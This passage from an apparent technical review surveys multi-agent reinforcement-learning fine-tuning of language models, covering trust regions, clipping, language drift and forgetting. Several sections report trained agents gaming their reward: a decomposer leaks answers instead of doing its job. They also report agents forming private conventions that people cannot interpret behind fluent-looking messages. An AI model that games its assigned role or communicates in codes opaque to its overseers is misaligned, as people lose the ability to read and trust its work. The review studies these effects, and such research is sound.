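| Alignment to the old agent | 2.9 | 85.3 |

Most of the initial damage came from differences in formatting. Matching the formats removed 12.1 points of the drop, and alignment removed another 3.3. Alignment had a larger effect on later learning, adding 8.5 points to final accuracy. The KL comparison requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so this procedure wouldn't work directly between unrelated model families.

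Alignment could weaken the new model's pretrained abilities, because it keeps the team's conversations familiar by training an 8-billion-parameter model to write like a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trust region is then centred on the old agent's behaviour, which may be far from the new model's own pretrained state. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the new agent lost any general ability as a result.

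### Other ways to handle the shift

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented a closely related method, Sequential Agent Tuning (*SAT*), at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS. Yi Xie and Bo Liu worked on both SAT and TeamTR. Like TeamTR, SAT updates the agents in turn within KL limits, and its theory also assumes that each agent trains on conversations from the partly updated team.

However, the algorithm collects conversations only once per stage. It reweights them for later agents with ratios capped at 1, so it can lower the weight of messages that have become less likely but can't raise the weight of those that have become more likely. In the unit-conversion example, the few recorded plans with a conversion would still count for 5% of the data's original total weight, when they should count for 60%. Xie and colleagues include the resulting bias in the bound's estimation error, so the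 guarantee remains formally correct but is weaker.

SAT's trust region also differs from TeamTR's. It puts the new policy first in the KL divergence and aims to limit the divergence in every conversation state, whereas TeamTR limits the average. Checking every state is impossible, so the algorithm measures the divergence in the states it has sampled and undoes part of the update if a high percentile of those values is too large. The policy can therefore still change a lot in states that rarely come up.

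SAT's replacement experiments suggest that a team can take on new members without starting again. The experiments began with three Qwen3-4B models and measured the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of detective puzzles.

| Team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original, three Qwen3-4B models | 56.5 |
| Two replaced with Qwen3-8B | 66.9 |
| The same mix of sizes, trained from scratch | 66.5 |
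| One replaced with Llama 3.1-8B | 55.9 |
| All three replaced with Qwen3-8B | 70.4 |

A larger model didn't always help, since the Llama replacement slightly lowered the score. The paper's main comparison is less reliable because the paper gives two different scores for the same team. Its abstract reports that the team of three 4-billion-parameter models beat Qwen3-32B on AIME, and the main results table gives that team 86.3% on AIME 2024. But the text gives it 70.3%, well below Qwen3-32B's 81.4%, and only the lower figure is consistent with the average of 56.5 above.

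Engineers can also avoid the problem by training only one agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes freezing the sub-agents and training only the orchestrator, which assigns their work, as the cheapest and most common arrangement. The sub-agents keep their existing abilities because their weights don't change, but this may limit what the team can learn. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), training the main agent and its sub-agents together consistently beat training the main agent alone on real-world benchmarks. Training was also steadier when the data stayed closer to what the current agents would write, which agrees with TeamTR's results.

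### What a limit on each update leaves open

TeamTR's guarantee covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that write simultaneously or make overlapping tool calls. The method can still help when tools change the state of the conversation. On τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, a three-agent team succeeded in 52.9% of attempts with TeamTR and 45.6% with sequential training. The agents in that experiment took turns, so the result provides little evidence about agents that act at the same time.

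Xie and colleagues also calculate a "certificate" during training, which estimates a lower bound on improvement. On AIME 2025, it stayed below the measured improvement overall and tracked it. They call it a diagnostic rather than a literal guarantee for each stage, because it relies on sampled KL values and a rough substitute for the unknown estimation error. To check the sampled KL, they recalculated it with half of the token positions. In 2.4% of cases near the limit, this changed whether an update counted as within the radius. The estimate is therefore fairly consistent, but they didn't compare it with the exact KL divergence.

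The trust region also moves with the agent, so its radius, like PPO's clip range, doesn't limit total drift. Suppose an agent chooses between two messages and initially gives one a probability of 1%. In the extreme case where every update used the full radius of 0.01 to favour that message, its probability would be above 99% after 20 updates. TeamTR's main runs lasted 30 or 40 stages, and each stage updated every agent once.

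The experiments also don't measure whether the agents kept their general abilities. The benchmarks measure how well the team solves problems, mostly of the kinds it trained on, and a team can improve while one of its agents stops doing its job. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, found this in a team whose first agent was supposed to break a question into smaller ones for a weaker model to solve. As accuracy rose, the share of the smaller questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. Adding a penalty that kept the first agent to its role eliminated 86% of the accuracy gain.

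In a second team, a model was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues changed the passages to imply the opposite answer and checked whether the model followed them. It followed the changed passages 86% of the time before reinforcement learning and 54% afterwards, close to the 50.6% expected from a model that ignores the passage. Its accuracy on the unchanged questions had still improved. They trained both teams with REINFORCE, which has no clip, so these results don't show whether clipping would have prevented the change.

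## Do agents trained together keep ordinary language and general skills?

The teams that Cao and colleagues trained became more accurate while some of their agents stopped doing their assigned jobs. Agents' language can also deteriorate while their team becomes more accurate. Researchers first measured this deterioration in small neural networks that played communication games.

### The translation game

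*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which one agent translates a French sentence into English and a second translates that English into German. Both agents had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. In the game, the English-writing agent's reward was the log-probability that its partner assigned to the correct German sentence. The partner learned directly from the correct German, and nothing rewarded good English.

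The sentences were photo captions that also had human-written English versions, so Lee and colleagues could compare the messages with ordinary English. They used BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

| Training in the game | English messages | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German-writing agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
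| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with image and language-model rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. Messages dropped small grammatical words and repeated others. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where a child appeared, and its partner still wrote the correct German word. No training data linked the two words, so the agents must have developed this usage during the game. Training only the German-writing agent gave 6 of the 8 points, so most of the improvement didn't require any change to the English.

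The language-model reward was higher for messages to which a separate model of English assigned high probability. It made the messages more fluent, but fluent messages can still have the wrong meaning. The image reward, which the paper calls visual grounding, was higher when another model could match the message to the right photo. With both rewards, and a language model trained on photo captions instead of Wikipedia text, the English score reached 26.24, less than a point below its starting value. The German also improved, so keeping the messages close to English did not make the German worse in this game.

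Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a remedy that needs neither images nor a separate language model. It repeats three steps:

1. Copy the English-writing agent and train the copy, called the teacher, on the game with its partner for a limited time.
2. Have the teacher translate a set of French sentences, and train the original agent, called the student, to imitate these translations for a limited number of steps.
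3. Let the German-writing agent adapt to the student, then start again with a new copy.

Seeded iterated learning assumes that a student with limited practice picks up regular patterns and misses the teacher's odd habits. In this version of the translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. But the method protected the English only while it was running. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply each time.

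Another remedy is to keep training on human translations during the game. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same researchers found that this worked for about 150,000 steps, after which the English score suddenly collapsed. Around that time, the gradients from the game and from the human translations began to point in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse and produced messages that looked fluent, but the model gave a lower probability to English that people had written. Fluent messages are therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge of a language. Combining the two methods prevented the collapse and partly corrected the lower probabilities.

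None of these experiments used a clipped ratio. They show that training agents on a shared task reward can make them drift from ordinary language, but they don't show how well clipping would limit that drift.

### Fluent messages with private meanings

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested whether people could understand agents that had learned to communicate with each other. A speaker agent saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener agent had to pick the scene described. After the two agents had trained together, people took the listener's place. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on difficult pairs of scenes.

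| Speaker | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, not trained on the game | 77 | 78 |
| Trained on the game from random weights | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning model, fine-tuned on the game | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Frozen captioning model with a trained reranker | 83 | 86 |

The speaker trained from random weights communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant. People also did worse with a captioning model after it was fine-tuned on the game. A KL penalty for moving away from the original captioning model restored most of the lost fluency but less than half of the lost accuracy with people.

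The reranker avoids this by leaving the captioning model's weights unchanged. The model writes 20 captions of the target scene, and a small trained network chooses which one to send. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that this works only if the samples include a suitable message, which a general language model that conditions only weakly on the task might never produce.

They distinguish three kinds of language drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. In semantic drift, the words no longer fit what they describe. In pragmatic drift, the partner takes a message to mean something that a person wouldn't. To isolate pragmatic drift, they had the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. They then let the game's reward change more of the agents' weights.

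| What the game's reward could change | With training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88 | 92 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92 | 90 |
| Also both agents' image networks | 96 | 88 |

When more of the weights were trainable, the agents communicated better with each other but slightly worse with people. In one game, the speaker described one of two scenes as "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. People had to guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The agents had apparently given the caption an extra meaning, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

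An agreement like this can form without any update exceeding the limit. Suppose two captions are true of both scenes and the speaker initially sends each half the time. The pair gradually adopts a code in which one caption means the brighter scene and the other the darker one. If every update lowers the probability of the wrong caption by a fifth, the speaker follows the code more than 99% of the time after 18 batches, and no ratio ever leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The listener can learn its part just as gradually. If the target is the brighter scene in half the games, each caption still makes up half of all messages, so word counts don't change.

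A penalty tied to the original model would detect this change, which is a KL divergence of about 0.64 per message. But a speaker could move just as far by learning a useful skill, such as choosing the one caption that fits only the target. Testing the speaker with a listener from outside the pair can distinguish the two cases, which measuring divergence alone can't do. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried training speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions and so couldn't develop a private code with them. This raised the KL-penalised speaker's accuracy with people from 69% to 75%, but the accuracy of a speaker that kept practising captioning during the game fell from 71% to 68%.

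### Language models that negotiate with copies of themselves

Large language models start with far better English than these small networks, but a reward for correct answers still doesn't depend on how the text before the answer is worded. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that such a reward allows a single model's language to drift by any amount, whereas imitating a fixed set of texts bounds the drift. Actual training may produce much less drift than the reward allows.

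In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more language drift than supervised training when the task required behaviour that it couldn't draw out of the base model. This qualifies the earlier finding that training a model on its own answers keeps it close to its starting point. They also found that separate runs from the same model and data produced models that write differently. A model from one run might therefore misunderstand messages from a model from another, even before any multi-agent training.

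Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested what happens when a pretrained model practises with itself. (This is not the Liao who developed MARFT.) Two copies of GPT-3.5 discussed how to divide a set of books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each player. Each player then privately submitted the items it would take, and both scored zero unless the two lists added up to the full set.

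Each player's reward was its own points plus λ times the other player's points. The game was cooperative when λ = 1, mixed when λ = 0 and strictly competitive when λ = −1. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games and then learned to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. This method has no probability ratio to clip. The table covers the cooperative and mixed games. Scores with people are the best over the rounds tested, and agreement is the percentage of games that ended with matching lists.

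| Goal | Partner | Score before | Score after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 91.0 |
| Cooperative | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7 | 64.0 |
| Mixed | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 96.4 |
| Mixed | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement carried over to people, which is encouraging because the model never trained with them. But the trained model reached agreement much less often with people than with its copies. Some of the gap came from human mistakes, such as not reading long messages to the end. In the cooperative game, scores with people also peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

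The agents' language held up fairly well on the measures used. Messages that contradicted the game's facts or an earlier agreement fell from about a quarter of all messages to about 5%. Dialogues in the mixed game became shorter and used fewer different words, while those in the cooperative game became longer and kept their vocabulary.

The model had mainly learned to follow the rules and finish the game. When mixed games with people ended in agreement, scores didn't improve with training. The study didn't test skills outside the game, so it can't show whether the model became worse at anything else.

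Under strict competition, the model learned a private convention of submitting the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose the players agree that one gets three books and the other gets two hats. If both players submit the other's items, the two lists still add up to the full collection and the game accepts them. If only one player does this, both submit the same list and score zero.

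Agreement between copies of the model rose during training, but the model didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it failed to agree with people in about 95% of games. Liao, Tomlin and Klein think that so few competitive games succeeded at first that the model learned from whatever happened to work, including reversed lists. Within ten rounds of training, a large pretrained model can develop a convention that works only with its copies, even though its messages may look normal.

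### Teams trained on games, discussion and code

*SPIRAL* (2025) is the most direct evidence that training with other agents can improve general skills. It used reinforcement learning to train one model to play text-based zero-sum games against itself, and calculated advantages separately for each role. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), this training significantly improved the model's results on maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

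A model that reasons better may still have lost other abilities. In Zhu and colleagues' supervised models, instruction following fell sharply even as maths improved. SPIRAL's players also competed and shared all their weights, so its result may not apply to separate agents that cooperate.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes MAPoRL, which trains several language-model agents to work together. The agents answer a question independently and then discuss it. A verifier scores both the answers and the discussion, and all the agents share the reward. More rounds of discussion improved collaboration, which the paper attributes to the joint training. Unlike a reward for the final answer alone, scoring the discussion gives the agents some reason to write messages that a reader outside the team can follow.

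Liu and colleagues reported high-quality results from their writing and coding teams. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports accuracy of 96.0% to 99.5% on planning tasks, compared with 14% to 47% for a single agent trained with reinforcement learning. It also reports average gains of 3.87% to 7.62% on coding and 9.0% to 17.93% on maths. Training made the agents more specialised in their roles, which helps the team. However, an agent could become worse as a general assistant while improving at planning, and the team's score would not fall.

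These comparisons were with frozen models or single-agent training. They show that joint training can be useful, but they don't isolate the effect of clipping on the agents' earlier abilities.

### Unfamiliar partners

Pairing agents that didn't train together can expose a private convention. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes one such test, inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents trained by the same method but with different random seeds. Agents trained only with copies of themselves often do badly in this test, because each run produces its own arbitrary conventions. For a reasoner and an actor, engineers could train the team twice and pair the reasoner from one run with the actor from the other.

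A low score with unfamiliar partners wouldn't by itself prove that training had done damage, because models can fail to coordinate without having learned private conventions in joint training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier language models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games. They attribute this mainly to a poor understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes.

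Results from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, are more favourable. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents. These mixed teams scored between the averages for all-o4-mini teams (11.3) and all-Grok 3 Mini teams (14.9). Traditional reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The evidence is preliminary, and the experiment used only one pair of off-the-shelf models without training them as a team.

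To measure the effect of joint training, researchers would need to test the same models with the same unfamiliar partners before and after training. They would also need to keep message formats the same, because format differences caused most of the immediate drop in performance when an agent was replaced in the TeamTR experiments.

### MARFT's own evidence

Liao and colleagues tested MARFT only on maths, using adapters on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming. They trained one team of agents on English problems from MATH and another on Chinese problems from CMATH.

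| Test | Untrained team | Trained on English problems | Trained on Chinese problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (English) | 47.2% | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.2% |

Both teams also improved on GSM8K, which neither had trained on, reaching 78.7% and 79.4%. The gains across languages and datasets suggest that the agents learned more than how to handle one set of problems. But the gains are small. The rise from 47.2% to 49.8% amounts to 13 more correct answers out of 500, and the standard error of a score on a test of that size is about 2.2 percentage points. Using two agents instead of one had already added 6.8 points without any training.

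The appendix raises a more basic problem for the claim that clipping preserves pretrained abilities. The clip range was 0.2, but the listed settings specify one pass over each batch and one minibatch. The optimizer therefore took a single gradient step before the agents generated new text, and clipping should never have taken effect. The published code also skips an update if the estimated KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch exceeds 0.02, but this divergence is close to zero on fresh data, so the code would rarely skip one. If the training code used only the latest batch, as its "on-policy" comment implies, clipping can't explain why the agents kept their maths skills.

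If the collapsing runs that Liao and colleagues stopped early used the same settings, the clip was inactive in those runs too, so they don't show that an active clip fails to prevent collapse. The objective also included a small bonus for randomness, which may have contributed to the collapse. Stopping early limits what the final scores can show about preservation, because it leaves out the part of training where the damage was greatest.

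The paper's other experiments compare one agent with two, whole-message training with token-level training, and different ways of initialising the value model. None removes the clip, changes its range or adds a penalty on distance from the original model. Liao and colleagues don't report how far the agents drifted from that model, how they scored on general knowledge or safety, how readable their messages were, or how well they worked with partners from another run. They leave tests of programming, the base model's speciality, to future experiments. The small adapters, a learning rate of one millionth, fresh data at every step and early stopping could each have helped to preserve the agents' abilities, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

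## How much new behaviour does a tight limit prevent?

An agent in a team may need habits that its pretrained model almost never shows, such as handing part of a problem to another agent or ending a message with an agreed tag. A limit that protects old abilities also makes the agent learn these habits more slowly. How much more slowly depends on how rare the new behaviour is at the start and on whether the limit restrains increases in probability, decreases or both.

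### From rare to common

A ratio limit falls hardest on rare tokens, because a fifth of a tiny probability is a tiny amount. If every batch raises a token's probability by the full factor 1 + ε, then going from p₀ to p takes

$$n=\frac{\ln(p/p_0)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}$$

batches, rounded up. The table gives the number needed to reach 50%. The narrowest range is the one that gave steady results for game-playing teams in the multi-agent PPO experiments.

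| Starting probability | Upper limit 1.05 | Upper limit 1.2 | Upper limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 81 | 22 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 128 | 35 | 26 |
| 0.001% | 222 | 60 | 44 |

Real training can be slower than in the table, because most updates never reach the limit, or faster, because a gradient step can overshoot it. With one gradient step per batch, clipping has no effect, so the table doesn't apply.

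The main obstacle to learning very rare behaviour is that the model seldom produces it, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If a batch contains 512 answers and each has one opportunity to use a particular token, a token with a probability of 1% appears about five times per batch, while one with a probability of 0.001% appears about once in 195 batches. Widening the clip range wouldn't solve this problem, because clipping matters most for behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

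New message formats usually involve several unfamiliar tokens in a row, so it also matters whether the ratio is computed for each token or for the whole message. Suppose a request to another agent needs three tokens, each with a probability of 10% given the tokens before it, so the whole request has a probability of 0.1%. If the limit of 1.2 applies to each token, all three probabilities can rise at once, and the request can pass 50% after 12 batches. If the limit applies to the probability of the whole request, passing 50% takes 35 batches.

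### Raising only the upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO soon produced nearly identical answers to some questions. The model's entropy had collapsed. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Identical answers get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

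DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which gives the probabilities of rare tokens slightly more room to rise in each batch. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening that limit would let training push those probabilities towards zero, after which the model could no longer sample the tokens.

With this change, entropy stayed higher and the answers were more varied. *Scaling Up RL* also found that Clip-Higher was one of three methods that reduced entropy collapse to varying degrees. Comparisons between DAPO as a whole and GRPO are weaker evidence about the clip range. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) explains that DAPO also samples questions and weights tokens differently, and drops the KL penalty.

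### Why the two limits have opposite effects

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of clipping by considering random rewards. When the reward is unrelated to the answer, upward and downward pushes on each token's probability cancel on average, and expected entropy barely changes without clipping. The upper limit removes some upward pushes on tokens that have already become more likely, so the remaining pushes make them less likely on balance. The lower limit removes some downward pushes on tokens that have already become less likely, so their probability tends to recover.

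In one of their two simplified models of training, the change in entropy at a given point in the text is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx c\,\big[\,p\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-q\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big]$$

Here c is a positive constant, p is the probability that the current policy picks a token below the lower limit, and q is the probability that it picks one above the upper limit. $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the average values of −ln π for these two groups of tokens, and −ln π is large for rare tokens.

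Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each. The entropy is 0.56, and −ln π is 4.61 for a rare token but only 0.11 for the common one. If the clipped tokens are rare, both brackets are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. If the common token were clipped instead, the signs would reverse. Pretrained language models usually put most of their probability on a few tokens, so Park and colleagues expect the first pattern. Their proof gives each token its own adjustable weight at every point in the text, unlike a real model. However, their maths experiments showed that adjusting the two limits could control entropy and improve exploration.

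A tight limit therefore doesn't always suppress variety. Tightening the lower limit helps to preserve it.

Qi and colleagues tested how this affects learning speed by removing one or both limits for tokens whose old probability was below 10%. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28 for all other tokens.

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Learning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
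| Upper only | Little faster than the baseline | Stayed high |
| Lower only | Much faster at first, then performance dropped | Collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable | No collapse |

In these runs, more variety didn't by itself make the model learn faster, and being able to abandon bad rare tokens quickly mattered more for speed than Clip-Higher's rationale suggests. The runs measured training reward and entropy but not whether the model kept its other abilities.

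More entropy isn't always desirable either. When training collapsed in Liao and colleagues' multi-agent teams, the agents' choices had become much more random, so raising the upper limit probably wouldn't have helped.

### Studies that measure both gain and loss

The runs by Shenfeld and colleagues described earlier trace a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one score without losing on the other. For supervised training on science questions and tool use, the frontier fell slowly at first and then steeply as the model approached its best new-task accuracy. For reinforcement learning, it was nearly flat, so higher new-task accuracy came with little loss on the other score.

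In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks one after another, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, which was 34.5% before training.

| Method | Just after learning each task | After the last task | Points lost |
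|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |

In this model, the penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points but reduced initial learning by 0.7 points. Across three model sizes, it consistently reduced initial learning but didn't consistently improve final accuracy. Luo and colleagues point out that the penalty measures drift on the new task's prompts, where behaviour has to change, whereas forgetting depends on drift on the old tasks' prompts. GSPO forgot the most but still finished ahead of both GRPO versions because it had learned much more.

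The training also damaged abilities the model had before the sequence began. Its average score on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with unpenalised GRPO and to 50.9 with GSPO. A high learning rate may explain part of the drop. Luo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ on all the model's weights, and smaller rates have broken other runs.

Those other runs come from *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026), which measured gain and loss separately for each question. Gain is the rise from a question's initial success rate to the best rate reached so far, and loss is the fall from that best rate to the current one. If success on a question goes from 20% to 70% and then back to 50%, the gain is 50 points, the loss is 20 and the net improvement is 30. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on maths produced an average gain of 28.2 points and an average loss of 17.5, so the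 model lost more than half of what it had gained. The questions came from the same subject as the training data, so this loss doesn't directly measure the effect on unrelated abilities.

On programming, a KL penalty with β = 0.01 preserved the model's ability to solve most of the problems it could originally solve within 64 attempts. It also sharply reduced the gain, so retention again came at the expense of learning. On maths, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 both reduced the gain, and the model still forgot more than when training replayed its earlier correct answers without a KL penalty. The penalties therefore did not give the best available trade-off between retention and learning.

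Larger steps harmed both new learning and pretrained abilities. When Shen and colleagues raised the learning rate on maths to 3 × 10⁻⁶ or 6 × 10⁻⁶, ordinary training collapsed, and the KL penalty didn't consistently prevent it. The clip range was 0.2, but the listed batch and minibatch sizes were equal. If the optimizer made one pass over each batch, as is usual, clipping never took effect, and these runs show the effect of step size rather than clip range.

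Forgetting can also stop new learning. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The untrained model solved 0.4% of them with one attempt and 22.4% with 64. Training largely stalled within 150 steps, and the final model solved 31.8% with either one attempt or 64. Once the model stopped producing correct answers to a puzzle, training had nothing to reinforce, so the model couldn't relearn how to solve it.

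Supervised training gives the clearest example of the trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old abilities. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a KL penalty with practice on text similar to the original training data. With the penalty's coefficient β set to 0.01, the models forgot almost nothing but learned the new task slightly less well. With β = 0.001, they learned it as well as under ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. The looser setting was therefore better than ordinary fine-tuning, and only the choice between the two coefficients involved a trade-off.

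These results suggest that loosening a very tight limit improves new learning but somewhat weakens old abilities, and that loosening it past a certain point damages both. The robot experiment described earlier is the best evidence that this happens with clipping, since the unclipped model did worse on its old tasks and slightly worse on the new one. TeamTR's team scores also peaked at a middle radius. But the robot experiment compared only ε = 0.2 with no clipping, so it doesn't show where that point is.

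### What changes inside the model

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the trade-off in the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on science questions. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. To find the heads involved in answering a chemistry question, they ran the model on the question and on an altered version, for example with the answer labels swapped. They then searched for a circuit, their term for a small set of heads whose activity, when copied from the altered run into the original one, changed the answer accordingly.

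| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Share of the original circuit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 51.6% | 100% |
| Supervised | About 265 | 46.0% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 296 | 51.4% | 68% |

Supervised training adapted to the science questions faster than reinforcement learning, but it disrupted more of the circuit and caused the model to forget more of its earlier abilities.

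Some overlap with the original circuit is expected by chance. On average, a random set of heads would include 46.0% of the original circuit if it were the size of the supervised model's circuit, and 51.4% if it were the size of the reinforcement-learning circuit. The supervised model's 52% is therefore only 6 points above chance, and about a third of the gap between the two methods comes from circuit size. Either supervised training reorganised the circuit almost completely or the search finds somewhat different heads each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations.

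The two models being compared also had different starting points. According to the method section, reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, so it may have restored parts of the circuit that supervised training had disrupted. The circuit was for chemistry questions, which are close to the new task, so its survival is only indirect evidence about the mechanisms behind older skills.

The reinforcement-learning model forgot less despite having the larger KL divergence from the original model, which goes against the idea that staying close to the original's outputs preserves its abilities. With one model and one task, this result isn't enough to overturn the correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found, but it is a reason not to treat output drift as a complete measure of damage. Rojas Nunez and colleagues used no KL penalty and took two updates per batch. They didn't vary the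 clip, so the slower learning can't be attributed to clipping.

### Moving far first and transferring the gain

If small updates leave much of the useful information in a batch unused and large updates damage the model, engineers could make a large update to a copy of the model and transfer only part of the change to the original. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) develops this idea into a two-stage method, ERPD.

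They first tested how much a model could learn from a single batch. They collected answers to about 1,000 prompts from two small reasoning models and kept training the models on the same answers. The models typically needed dozens of gradient steps to learn all they could, compared with the four or so that are common in practice. One model was worse after six steps than at the start, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that reusing data was harmful. With many more steps, performance levelled off while the models kept drifting. Tightening the KL limit only lowered the best score they reached.

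ERPD's first stage therefore trains a copy hard on one batch, with only a weak limit. This copy serves as a teacher. The second stage returns to the old model and gives each token in the batch its own advantage:

$$\hat A(s,a)=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

If the teacher raised the probability of "multiply" from 0.30 to 0.90, that token's advantage is +1.10. If it lowered the probability of "divide" from 0.70 to 0.10, the advantage is −1.95. The optimizer rescales these advantages and trains the old model on them with PPO's ordinary clipped objective. Unlike GRPO's advantages, they can differ between tokens in the same answer.

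The resulting models matched or beat their teachers on maths with a much smaller KL divergence from the old model, so much of the teachers' drift was evidently unnecessary. When hard training doesn't produce a better teacher, the method can also extract a signal from a deliberately degraded one. Chen, Wang and Yan improved Qwen3.5-27B this way.

The amount of new behaviour a limit allows therefore depends partly on how well the training signal uses the available distance. But the second stage can't separate the teacher's useful changes from the rest, so it follows them all and relies on the limit to keep the total small. Like PPO's clip, that limit applies to each round separately. And since the teacher learns from answers the old model has already written, ERPD doesn't solve the problem of behaviour that never appears in the batch.

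### Different limits for different roles

An instruction-tuned model can already do some of what a team needs, such as writing a plan or checking an answer when asked, and training mostly has to make it do so more reliably. A role description can make an agreed message format more likely without changing the model's weights. If it raises the format's starting probability from 0.1% to 10%, the idealised number of batches needed to reach 50% falls from 35 to 9. Supervised examples can also raise the starting probability, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments a supervised warm-up removed most of the clipped models' advantage in instruction following.

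Knowing when to delegate is harder to teach through a prompt, because it depends on the other agents' abilities, which the model has to discover. Single-agent results show that reinforcement learning can build such habits in models that initially perform poorly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in five interactive environments. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on simulated household tasks rose from 13.2 to 91.8.

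Behaviour learned in one environment sometimes lowered performance in another. After training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid actions at every step, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on an online shopping task fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The model may have come to rely on the list, which the shopping task doesn't provide. Training the same model on shopping raised its BabyAI score from 67.0 to 79.2, so the damage depended on what the model learned, not just on how much it was trained. When Xi and colleagues trained models in several environments in turn, they found little forgetting of the earlier ones.

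Engineers can give each agent a different ε because each has its own clipped term. The guarantee that Sun and colleagues derived for teams depends on the sum of the agents' total variations. For a three-agent team with a total allowance of 0.30, engineers could therefore allot 0.20 to an agent learning to delegate and 0.05 to each of two agents with familiar jobs, instead of 0.10 to each agent.

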